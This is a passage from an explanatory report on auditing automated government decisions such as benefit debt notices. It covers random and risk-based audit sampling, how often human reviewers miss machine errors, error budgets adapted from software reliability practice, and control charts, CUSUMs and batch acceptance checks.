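The estimated error rate becomes unstable when some decisions have a very small chance of being reviewed. With only 10 reviews of unflagged notices, each error found among them counts as 400 errors, so finding one more would raise the estimated error rate by 8 percentage points. The even split finds 15 more errors than a fully random sample and has nearly the same margin of error, so it is a sensible choice for this agency.

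### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and risk-based selection. Its National Research Program audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, drawn at random within groups based on income and tax credits. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, and the IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report. Other audits aim to collect unpaid tax and focus on particular issues. The IRS chooses some of them with a risk score called the Discriminant Function, which it builds from the results of the random audits.

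Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. In each simulated year, they used each of several selection methods to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Audit results arrived a year later, as they often do in real audits. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times.

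| Selection method | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimates | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amounts, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Weighted random selection | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

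The spread is the standard deviation across the repeated simulations, as a percentage of the true average. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted amounts found more than three times as much tax as auditing at random, but it gave biased estimates of average underreporting. Making about a tenth of the audits random reduced that bias by more than half.

Henderson and colleagues' own method, in the last row, groups returns by predicted risk and samples more heavily from the riskier groups. Within each group it picks at random, so the researchers could weight the results. It found 93% as much tax as the purely targeted method, and its estimates had almost no bias. But the estimates varied a great deal, and a typical one was off by about 25%, compared with about 15% for a fully random sample of the same size.

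The IRS might accept that uncertainty because its audits bring in revenue. An agency watching for a sudden fault should give up some targeted reviews for a steadier estimate. Its remaining targeted reviews also need a different aim. The IRS uses scores to find people who have paid too little, but an agency trying to limit the harm from its own decisions needs to find people it has treated wrongly.

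Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the simulation, more than half of the random audits found less than $200. An agency can reduce that burden by checking its own records first and contacting the person only when the records can't settle the case.

### France's random sample

CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, uses both a random sample and a risk model to choose which files to check. Its local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Every year they fully check 6,000 randomly chosen files, according to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). In 2024 they also made 166,000 checks based on the risk model.

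The random checks began in 2009 with 10,500 recipients. An official explained to the Assemblée nationale that CNAF could not estimate total fraud from the cases it had already detected, because it had found them through targeted checks. It would still be hard for CNAF to weight the results of targeted checks to produce such an estimate, because nobody knows each household's chance of selection. Inspectors work from a list ranked by risk, but they also consider other information and plan home visits to reduce travel.

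CNAF used 12,000 randomly selected files from 2022 and 2023 to build the model it introduced in January 2026. The model is designed to predict overpayments of at least €600 lasting at least six months, which CNAF found in 18% of those files. It is not designed to detect underpayments, although these make up a quarter of the money that all of CNAF's checks correct. CNAF can use the random files to measure how often overpayments and underpayments occur.

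CNAF will leave the model unchanged for several years instead of updating it with the results of targeted checks. With such updates, groups that inspectors checked more often would account for more of the known errors, and the model might then select them even more often. But a fixed model can become outdated. The previous one was built on data from 2015 to 2017 and was used until the end of 2025, despite major changes to benefits in 2019 and 2021. CNAF plans to compare the new model's results with those from randomly selected cases, which should show whether it still finds more errors than chance.

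A random sample can show whether a group has more errors, but a court may still find it unfair to check that group more often. CNAF acknowledges that its model selects poorer households more often than better-off ones. In January 2026, ten organisations joined fifteen others in challenging CNAF's risk scoring as discriminatory before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

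Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has refused even to say whether it trained its risk models on random samples. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, requested information for three years, but the agency argued that disclosure could help fraudsters. Knowing that a random sample exists does not help anyone avoid being picked for it, though the agency's argument may justify keeping some details of a model secret.

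### How often reviewers miss errors

So far the calculations for the invented agency have assumed that reviewers catch every error. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compared 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms with research on how people behave. Most of the evidence suggested that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. They often follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

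Green wrote mainly about people who check an algorithm's output at the moment of decision. An auditor with time to interview a claimant and call an employer should do better, but more recent experiments suggest that auditors could have some of the same problems.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits difficult questions about SNAP. Some answered without help, and others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. On the questions used to test wrong suggestions, caseworkers without help answered 38% correctly, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

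Most of the chatbot's suggestions were right, so it still raised average accuracy by 21 points across the whole test. A caseworker advising clients may be better off using it. But an audit has to find the cases where the machine is wrong, and in those cases people were less accurate when they saw its answer.

Reviewers may also be worse at correcting an error that hurts someone if they think AI made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. When the work deserved 8, teachers' corrected grades were 22% further from the right grade if they thought the 5 came from AI. The label made no clear difference when the work deserved 2. The 22% gap was only about 0.3 points, and even teachers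 who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade were off by an average of 1.4 points, despite having a list of which answers were correct.

People also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers corrected 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. Bonuses for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference. Benefits staff know their rules better than these workers did, but when software misapplies a rule, it can repeat the error thousands of times.

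People do not always defer to software. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann and Fitzpatrick found that caseworkers seldom changed their decisions to match the scores. An agency can't assume that its reviewers trust the software too much or too little, so it has to measure how well they find errors.

### Hiding the machine's answer

In a blind review, the reviewer decides the case before seeing the automated decision. For a debt notice, the reviewer would receive the payslips and payment records, calculate what the person owes, and then compare the result with the notice. If the two differ, another official can settle the case, and the agency should keep the reviewer's original answer on record.

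Beck and colleagues found that workers rejected fewer of an AI's figures, including wrong ones, when they had to supply the right number for each one they rejected. An audit form could have the same effect if reviewers can accept a notice with one click but must write a page of reasons to reject it. Blind review also avoids this problem, because reviewers have to calculate the debt whether or not they end up agreeing with the machine.

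Reviewers also should not know whether the risk model flagged a notice, since they might check flagged notices more thoroughly. If they caught 80% of errors in the flagged half of the split sample and 40% in the other half, the weighted estimate would be (32 × 10) + (6 × 40) = 560 wrongful notices instead of 1,000.

Blind review does not help if a faulty data match has already put someone else's wages in the file. Blind reviewers also make mistakes. Without suggestions, caseworkers in the SNAP experiment answered only 49% of questions correctly, although the researchers had chosen difficult ones.

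### Using two reviewers

If two people review the same notice separately and each catches 60% of errors, together they might catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%. That assumes their mistakes are unrelated, but some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer catches 60% overall, but the pair catches only 75%.

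In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a list of documents that every file should contain would help them notice when something is missing.

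Assigning two reviewers to every notice doubles the work, so with 200 reviews a week the agency could check only 100 notices. This would widen the margin of error from 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The agency could instead assign a second reviewer to a random tenth of the sample and use disagreements between reviewers to find unclear rules or weak training.

### Planting known errors

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. An agency can measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding cases with known errors to their work without telling them which cases these are.

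Measuring the reviewers' catch rate matters because missed errors make the programme look more accurate than it is. Suppose the agency reviews 200 random notices in a faulty week and 40 of them are wrongful. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors will find 24, so the agency will report an error rate of 12% when the true rate is 20%. It would believe it was sending 600 wrongful notices a week when it was sending 1,000. If it knew the catch rate, it could divide 12% by 0.60 to get the true rate.

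*To Err Is Human* (2025) used 90 planted mistakes to test an AI system that checks published AI papers for errors. The system caught 60% of the planted mistakes, so it probably undercounted the mistakes in real papers. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checking AI assessments of teaching videos caught a smaller share of planted errors, 44%, and rejected 10% of the correct assessments.

False alarms like these can hide the problem. If the agency's reviewers catch 60% of wrongful notices but also reject 10% of correct ones, they will report 24 real errors and 16 false ones in the faulty week. The reported rate will be 20%, which happens to be right. But in an ordinary week, when the true rate is 2%, they will report 11%. The fault will then look like a rise from 11% to 20%, when the true rate has increased tenfold. The agency therefore needs to plant correct cases as well, and use both results:

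**true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)**

For the ordinary week, this gives (11% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 2%.

Ten planted errors a week would use 5% of the agency's reviewing time. If reviewers caught 30 of the 50 errors planted over five weeks, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If there were no false alarms, a reported error rate of 12% would then correspond to a true error rate between roughly 16% and 26%. Chance in the audit sample would widen that range. The agency can narrow it by combining results over several months, provided its reviewers and procedures stay much the same.

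The planted cases have to resemble the errors that actually occur. Suppose the agency planted only typing mistakes and its reviewers caught 82% of them, but the real errors came from a misapplied rule and the reviewers caught only 31% of those. If 20% of decisions were wrong, the reviewers would report 6.2%, and dividing by 0.82 to correct for missed errors would raise that only to 7.6%. Decisions overturned on appeal are a good source of realistic cases, once staff have changed the names. The agency can add faults found in other ways, since people do not appeal against every kind of error. It also has to keep the planted notices out of the system that sends letters, so that nobody receives a demand for an invented debt.

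## Deciding how many wrongful decisions to tolerate

An audit may show that 4% of an agency's debt notices are wrongful, but someone still has to decide whether 4% is bad enough to act on. If nobody decides until a fault appears, managers who want to keep sending notices can argue that the latest figure is acceptable. An error budget sets in advance how many failures the agency will tolerate and what it must do when it reaches that number.

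### How software teams use error budgets

Google uses error budgets to settle a recurring dispute between developers and the engineers who keep services running. Developers want to release new features quickly, while the engineers resist because each release might break something. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's site reliability book, describes how the two sides agree on a target for the quarter, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully. The other 0.01% is the error budget. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day could fail 250 of them and still meet that target. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither side can dispute the count. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget remains, and must stop when it runs out.

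Google does not aim for zero failures, because each improvement in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and users with a poor phone connection would not notice the difference.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary game service. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the error budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate the cause, even if the service is within its budget. Halting changes makes sense for Google because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages.

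### A budget for debt notices

Suppose the invented agency sends 20,000 notices over four weeks and decides to tolerate a 3% error rate. Its budget for that period is then 600 wrongful notices. At its ordinary error rate of 2%, it would send 400.

The burn rate is the speed at which a service uses up its budget. A burn rate of 1 would use exactly the whole budget by the end of the period. To calculate it, the agency divides the actual error rate by the tolerated one:

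**burn rate = 20% ÷ 3% = 6.7**

**time until the budget is gone = 28 days ÷ 6.7 = 4.2 days**

The faulty data match produces 1,000 wrongful notices a week, so it would use up a new budget of 600 in 4.2 days. Thurgood's policy is stricter because it always counts the previous four weeks. The agency would already have about 400 wrongful notices in its count when the fault began, and would pass 600 about a day and a half later. This method is better for an agency because the count never resets to zero at the start of a month.

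Two of the software rules need changing. Under one, Google's developers stop releasing new versions when they use up the budget, but the existing service keeps running. If the agency only froze changes to its software, the faulty match would go on producing 1,000 wrongful notices a week, so the agency has to stop sending the notices when it uses up its budget.

Thurgood's policy also lets a team carry on with other work if a company-wide network problem or another team caused the failure. An agency should not excuse itself this way. HMRC's wrongful Child Benefit suspensions began with travel data from the Home Office, but the claimants still lost their payments.

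### Fast-burn and slow-burn alarms

An agency should start looking for a fault before its budget is gone. Google Cloud recommends two alarms. A fast-burn alarm uses a short period to catch a sudden problem that would soon exhaust the budget. A slow-burn alarm uses a longer period to catch a smaller problem that would still exhaust the budget before the budget period ends.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests, as a starting point, calling an engineer if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. Those are burn rates of 14.4 and 6, which with a 3% tolerance would mean that 43% and 18% of notices were wrongful. The faulty data match would exceed the six-hour threshold but never the one-hour threshold. However, an agency that audits 200 notices a week would have only about seven results from any six hours.

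The agency needs slower alarms that suit its audit. The settings below assume that the agency picks those 200 notices at random and that reviewers catch every error.

| | Fast-burn alarm | Slow-burn alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Audited notices it counts | 60, from two days | 400, from two weeks |
| Wrongful notices that set it off | 6 (10%) | 14 (3.5%) |
| Burn rate at that point | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Fault it should catch | Error rate of 20% | Error rate of 4% |
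| Chance of catching it in one full sample | 99% | 73% |
| False alarms at the ordinary 2% | One every four years or so | Nearly one a year |
| Response | Stop sending notices | Look for the cause |

The slow-burn alarm is less reliable because an error rate of 4% is harder to tell apart from 2%. It can still justify an investigation, since investigating a false alarm does little harm.

Both alarms depend on quick audits. Google's monitoring system can record a failed request immediately, but nobody knows that a debt notice is wrongful until someone has checked the facts. If reviewers finish each notice within two days, the fast-burn alarm goes off on about the fourth day, after the software has sent about 570 wrongful notices. If reviews take four weeks, it goes off on day 30, after about 4,300 wrongful notices, or seven times the budget.

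Made-up cases could reveal some faults sooner. Google suggests sending artificial requests to services that get too few real ones to reveal a fault. The agency could run a hundred made-up claimants through its software every morning and compare the results with the correct answers. This would expose a misapplied rule within hours. It would probably miss a faulty match against another department's records, because the made-up claimants would not appear there. Google also warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures affecting real users, so the agency should leave the made-up cases out of its error rate.

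### Tolerances that governments already set

Governments set limits on payment errors, although they rarely call them budgets.

| Tolerance | Limit | What counts as an error | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP cost share | Below 6% of benefits | Overpayments and underpayments above a small allowance | Not counted |
| US improper payments | Below 10% of a programme's spending | Payments that were wrong, or that lacked enough documents to check | Outside the usual definition |
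| European Court of Auditors | 2% of spending | Money paid out in breach of the rules | Not counted |

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, treats errors above 2% as material, or serious enough to affect its opinion on whether the spending was lawful. All three limits apply to money that governments pay out, so the invented agency's wrongful demands would not count under any of them, except perhaps where they reduced a later payment.

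The 10% limit comes from Congress' *Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019* (2020). *Improper Payments*, an April 2026 report by Congress' audit office, GAO, defines improper payments as payments that an agency should not have made or that were for the wrong amount. The definition does not cover cases where someone wrongly received nothing. Of the $186 billion in improper payments that agencies estimated for fiscal 2025, 82% were overpayments and only 5% were underpayments.

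Federal agencies can also set a "tolerable" rate of improper payments for a programme. The White House budget office (OMB, 2021) defines this as the point where reducing errors further would significantly alter the programme's mission or waste money, for example by spending $2 to prevent $1 of improper payments. That test is reasonable when the government is protecting its own money, but it is a poor guide to wrongful debts, because the same sum matters far more to the person than to the treasury.

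A limit has little effect if programmes can exceed it year after year. GAO found that 19 of the 64 programmes with estimates for fiscal 2025 had improper payment rates of at least 10%. The rate for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, was 32.7%. GAO's *Agency Actions Needed to Help Save Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) identified seven agencies with programmes that had been at or above 10% for two to four consecutive years. An agency that breaches the limit must take corrective action, but its payments do not stop. Stopping them would harm the people who depend on the programme, so a hard limit suits debt notices better than benefit payments.

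SNAP's 6% limit has more force because exceeding it will cost states money. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) argue in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* that this cost encourages states to lower their error rates by denying food aid to eligible people.

The limit gives a state an incentive to turn away some households and enroll others. *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that a state lowers its error rate by enrolling any household whose expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. In a state with a 10% error rate, enrolling a retired person with a fixed pension and an expected error of 2% would lower the rate, while enrolling someone with irregular work and an expected error of 20% would raise it, even if that person was fully eligible. The limit therefore puts the most pressure on eligible people whose circumstances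 are hard to verify.

Corinth also shows that small overpayments reduce the measured error rate. If a state pays ten households $300 each and makes $300 of countable errors, its rate is 10%. If it then overpays eight of the correctly paid households by $50 each, those errors aren't counted because they fall within the $58 allowance, but they raise total benefits to $3,400, so the rate drops to 8.8%. An agency choosing which errors to count should check whether it could meet its target by making worse decisions.

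Chance also affects whether an audit finds that a programme has exceeded its limit, as it does with SNAP's narrow penalty bands. If the invented agency audits 800 notices over four weeks and finds that 3% are wrongful, the true rate could be between about 1.8% and 4.2%, or 360 to 840 wrongful notices.

SNAP's older penalty gives states the benefit of that doubt, which is fair when the consequence is a large fine. Pausing debt notices costs much less. Delaying a week's correct notices by a week would cost the agency about $6,000 in interest, so it can justify a pause with weaker evidence than it would need to punish anyone.

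### Whether an agency may spend its error budget

Google's method gives a team a budget of failures. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, the team can "spend the budget on anything we want", as long as it stays within the limit. Ideally, it would use the whole budget on the risks of launching new features quickly.

An agency cannot treat wrongful debts like failed page loads. A user whose page fails to load can try again a moment later, but someone who receives a wrongful debt notice has a legal right to a correct decision and may lose money before getting one. The agency could not defend that debt in court by showing that 97% of its other notices were correct. The benefit claimant also gets nothing in return for the error and cannot switch to another agency, whereas Google's users get new features sooner in return for some failures and can often switch to another company.

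Google makes a partial exception in its guidance for important requests that users will not repeat. For these requests, it accepts that investigating every failure may make sense and that an alarm comes too late. Many adverse actions are similar to these requests.

Every large system makes some wrongful decisions, whether or not anyone has set a limit. The hypothetical agency makes 100 a week even when its software works as intended. A tolerance of zero would halt the software permanently or, more likely, managers would learn to ignore the limit. Leaving the tolerance unstated is worse, because nobody then has to act, however high the error rate.

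CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* defends SNAP with a similar comparison, to the US tax gap, the share of tax owed that people don't pay, which was about 15% in 2021. This shows that other large systems are inaccurate too. But much of the tax gap comes from people misreporting their own income, so it does not help decide how many mistakes an agency may make against the people it serves.

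The reply justifies a limit that forces the agency to stop, but not using up whatever remains below it. In an ordinary four weeks the agency sends 400 wrongful notices, 200 below its limit of 600. A Google team with that much of its budget left could test less and release faster. If the agency did the same, it would be choosing to harm people who had done nothing wrong in order to save itself some effort. It should treat 600 as a ceiling and keep looking for ways to prevent the 400.

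A ceiling needs some rules that an ordinary error budget does not. It should be a fixed number as well as a percentage. If the agency doubled its output to 10,000 notices a week, a 3% tolerance would allow 1,200 wrongful notices every four weeks, whereas a fixed limit of 600 would require it to keep its error rate below 1.5%. The agency should also lower the limit when its ordinary error rate falls. Google notes that a team struggling to launch features may choose to loosen its target. In an agency, someone outside the team that sends the notices should make that decision and have to publish the reasons.

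Google wrote its guides for web services, so applying them to legal decisions is an extrapolation. Three design changes would answer more of the objection, though each has limits.

### Separate budgets for different harms

A single budget counts every error equally, however much harm it does. In Google's example of an app that stores people's contacts, engineers should quickly fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from appearing, while the app keeps running. But taking the whole service down is appropriate if the app shows one user's private contacts to another.

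The agency could have several limits for each four-week period:

| Type of error | Possible limit | Response if the agency exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debt, minor fault in the letter | 1,000 | Correct the letters |
| Wrongful demand, withdrawn before any deduction | 600 | Stop new notices |
| Wrongful deduction | 100 | Stop notices and deductions |
| Wrongful action that costs someone a home or medical care | 0 | Stop at the first case and investigate |

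Minor and serious errors need separate limits so that a fall in minor errors doesn't hide a rise in serious ones. Wrongful denials also need their own limit, because an agency could otherwise offset them by making fewer overpayments.

The zero limit is the hardest to enforce. If one of 20,000 notices led to an eviction, an audit of 800 would have only a 4% chance of including it. The agency would have to learn of such cases from appeals, complaints and advice charities. That would be too late to help the first person evicted, so a zero limit cannot replace an official's review beforehand.

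### A limit for the worst-affected group

An agency can stay within its overall budget while treating a small group very badly. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 notices go to people who work across a border, and a fault makes half of them wrongful. If the rest have the ordinary 2% error rate, the total is 200 + 392 = 592 wrongful notices, just within the 3% budget of 600. A 3% limit for the group itself would allow only 12.

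The audit of 800 notices would include about 16 from this group, and about eight of those would be wrongful. Anyone who looked at the group separately would notice. But if the group's error rate were 6%, the audit would find about one wrongful notice among the 16, and the agency would learn very little from that. The agency would have to audit more notices from small groups and weight the results.

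Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If the agency tested 20 groups and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect an average of one per round of tests. The agency also has to know which groups to check, and few people would have thought in advance to check HMRC's Northern Ireland claimants.

Thurgood's 20% rule helps protect groups that nobody has thought of. For the invented agency, 20% of the budget is 120 wrongful notices, so the 200 sent to cross-border workers would require an investigation once staff realised they shared a cause, even though the agency was still within its overall limit. Reviewers should therefore record why each notice was wrong as well as counting it.

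### Redress within the budget

The legal objection is much weaker if the budget does not change what the agency owes each person. Anyone who receives a wrongful notice should get a correction, a refund and compensation for any further loss, however many errors the agency has already made that month. The agency's written policy should also state that staying within budget is no defence in an appeal.

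Compensating people who are wrongly billed would not cost much in ordinary weeks. If the agency paid $100, on top of any refund, to each of the 400 people it wrongly billed in four weeks, it would spend $40,000. Finding those people would be harder, because an audit of 800 notices would identify about 16 of them and many of the others might never complain. When the agency finds an error, it should search for other cases with the same cause, even if its error rate is well below the limit.

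## Spotting a rise in errors with control charts and batch checks

An error budget limits how many wrongful notices an agency may send, whatever causes them. A control chart helps the agency notice that something has changed. If an error rate that has stayed near 2% for years rises to 4%, there is probably a new fault, and staff can look for it before the budget runs out. But audit results vary from week to week even when nothing has changed.

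### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose the invented agency uses 100 of its 200 weekly reviews to audit notices picked at random from all 5,000, and that reviewers catch every error. At the ordinary error rate of 2%, they find two wrongful notices in an average week. By chance alone, they find none in about 13% of weeks and at least four in about 14%. A manager who ordered an investigation whenever the count reached four, double the average, would order about seven a year even if the error rate never rose.

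A control chart has a limit that chance will rarely exceed. The usual choice is three standard deviations above the average:

**limit = 2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100) = 6.2%**

Seven errors in 100 notices trigger the alarm, because six are still below the limit. Chance alone produces seven or more errors about once in 246 weeks, or nearly five years.

If the faulty data match raises the error rate to 20%, the first week's audit will almost certainly trigger the alarm, because the chance of finding fewer than seven errors is less than 1 in 10,000. A rise to 4% is much harder to spot. The count reaches seven in only about one week in nine, so the alarm takes 9.4 weeks on average, and by then the agency has sent about 940 more wrongful notices than usual.

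The agency could lower the limit so that five errors raise the alarm. It would then notice a rise to 4% in less than three weeks on average, but it would also have a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Staff who investigate several false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

### Adding up small rises with a CUSUM

A plain control chart ignores every week but the latest. Five errors one week and six the next would not raise the alarm, although together they are nearly three times the usual number. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

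**new total = old total + errors this week − 3, or zero if the result is negative**

The 3 comes from a formula in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online statistics textbook. To detect a rise from two errors a week to four, the agency calculates (4 − 2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2) = 2.9 and rounds it to 3. The total usually falls or stays at zero in an ordinary week, but it tends to climb if the error rate doubles.

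Suppose the alarm goes off when the total reaches 6, and the error rate has just risen to 4%.

| Week | Errors in 100 audits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 (alarm) |

The plain chart would not have raised an alarm in any week, because none reached seven errors. The next table compares the average number of weeks before each alarm goes off.

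| True error rate | Plain chart | CUSUM, alarm at 5 | CUSUM, alarm at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (false alarm) | 246 | 206 | 460 |
| 4% | 9.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With its alarm set at 6, the CUSUM detects the rise to 4% about three weeks sooner than the plain chart and has roughly half as many false alarms. Detecting the rise sooner saves about 320 people from wrongful demands totalling $384,000. The plain chart is slightly faster at detecting large jumps, so factories often use both. The detection times count only weeks of audit results, and the agency also has to wait for reviewers to finish.

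The total cannot fall below zero because a long run of good weeks would otherwise push it so low that a new fault would take longer to set off the alarm. After a repair, the agency can restart the total at half the alarm level, so that the alarm goes off sooner if the repair has failed. In one of the textbook's examples, this head start cuts the average wait for an alarm from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more common.

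The textbook also gives a real case from Motorola, which was testing the wire connections in its sensors. A CUSUM chart signalled a problem at the tenth sample, and a plain control chart did so at the fourteenth.

### The Bristol and Shipman cases

Much of the published evidence on using these methods outside factories comes from medicine. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998. In a separate scandal, unusually many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used records from both cases to see when statistical monitoring could have detected the excess deaths.

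A sequential test adds up the evidence as each result arrives, until the total favours one of two explanations strongly enough. The explanations might be a normal death rate and one twice as high. A CUSUM is a version in which the running total never drops below zero. Risk adjustment accounts for how likely each patient already was to die.

For Bristol, the test could have raised the alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, while the operations in the study continued until 1995. For Shipman, it could have done so in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. This 12-year gap suggests that choosing the right baseline matters at least as much as choosing the right test.

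*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the earlier possible alarm at the end of 1985, when Shipman had already killed 64 patients by the paper's count. It also points out that nobody had the necessary data at the time. In a later feasibility study of 1,009 family doctors, 12 set off the alarm between 1993 and 1999, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

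If eleven out of twelve alarms are false, an alarm is very poor grounds for accusing anyone of murder. An agency can accept more false alarms when an alarm only pauses debt notices for a few days, but it should not use the same chart to discipline a caseworker.

England's health regulator has used CUSUMs to monitor hospitals since 2007. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that could track death rates for about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital organisations, or nearly 200,000 series in all. The regulator chose a strict threshold, intended to keep false alarms below about 10% of alerts, and the system produced around 30 alerts a quarter.

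Staff first checked whether the way a hospital recorded its data might explain an alert. They raised 42 of the 85 alerts from the year to July 2008 with the hospitals concerned. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led to an improvement plan. Hospitals therefore acted on some alerts, but the plans do not show that fewer patients died. Two of the paper's authors worked for the regulator.

Automated tests have also performed reasonably well against slower official methods. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied a sequential test to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. The test flagged six cases in which a hospital had an unusually high death rate in a particular year, compared with five in the state's public reports.

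### Benefits and tribunals

Published examples of a control chart or CUSUM leading an agency to stop issuing benefit, tax or tribunal decisions are much harder to find. In the closest examples, agencies use decision data more generally. Ray and Lubbers (2015) describe how the US Social Security Administration (SSA) analysed its disability decisions and used the results to improve training and give judges feedback. They credit this work with making decisions more accurate and consistent. However, GAO found that SSA had five types of quality review for hearing decisions, some of which might overlap, and had not evaluated whether they were effective.

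SNAP already collects the data a control chart needs. New Jersey, for example, completed about 67 reviews a month in fiscal 2023. If the state had used that year's national case error rate of 16% as its baseline, the three-sigma limit would have been 29.4%, so 20 errors in a month would have set off an alarm. Assuming the state's own rate was 31% all year, the chance of an alarm would have been about 63% in any given month, and the chance of at least one in the first three months would have been about 95%.

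### Checking a batch before it goes out

A control chart based on notices already sent cannot help the first people affected by a rise in errors. In a batch check, the agency holds a batch of notices, audits a random sample and releases the batch only if the sample passes.

The strictest batch check allows no errors in the sample. If 150 audited notices are all correct, the agency can be 95% confident that the batch's error rate is below about 2%, because a batch with 2% errors would produce a clean sample of that size only about 5% of the time (0.98^150). A much smaller sample is enough to catch a serious fault, since a batch with 20% errors would pass a 30-notice check only about once in 800 tries (0.8^30).

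But a check that allows no errors also stops many ordinary batches. At the agency's usual 2% error rate, 45% of batches would fail the 30-notice check and 95% would fail the 150-notice one. Most checks therefore allow a few errors. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines a plan by how many items to sample and how many may be defective before the batch fails.

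| Check | Passes at 2% errors | Passes at 4% | Passes at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 notices, no errors allowed | 55% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 150 notices, no errors allowed | 5% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 50 notices, up to 3 errors | 98% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 30 notices, sometimes 30 more | 98% | 83% | 1.1% |

The last row shows a double sample, a method described in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acceptance sampling plan for attributes*. The agency releases the batch if the first 30 notices contain no more than one error and holds it if they contain four or more. If there are two or three errors, staff audit another 30 and release the batch only if the total across all 60 is three or fewer. In an ordinary week, this averages 34 audits per batch and works almost as well as always auditing 50.

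Factories conventionally accept a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, according to *Chapter 2 Attribute Sampling Plans*. The second figure is too high for debt notices. If an agency checked its weekly 5,000 notices as one batch and 1,000 were wrong, it would have a one in ten chance of releasing those 1,000 wrongful demands.

Factories often inspect every item in a rejected batch and remove the bad ones. At 200 reviews a week, the agency would need 25 weeks to do this for a batch of 5,000 notices. Under a cap of 1,000 notices a week, it could instead send four batches of 250 and audit 50 notices from each, using all 200 reviews. If one batch failed, staff could examine its other 200 notices in a week, but they would have to hold new batches until they finished. At the full volume of 5,000 notices, the same checks would take 1,000 reviews a week.

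Staff also need to find out why a batch failed before resubmitting it. A batch with 10% errors has a 25% chance of passing the 50-notice check. If staff drew a new sample after each failure, the batch would have about a two in three chance of passing within four attempts.

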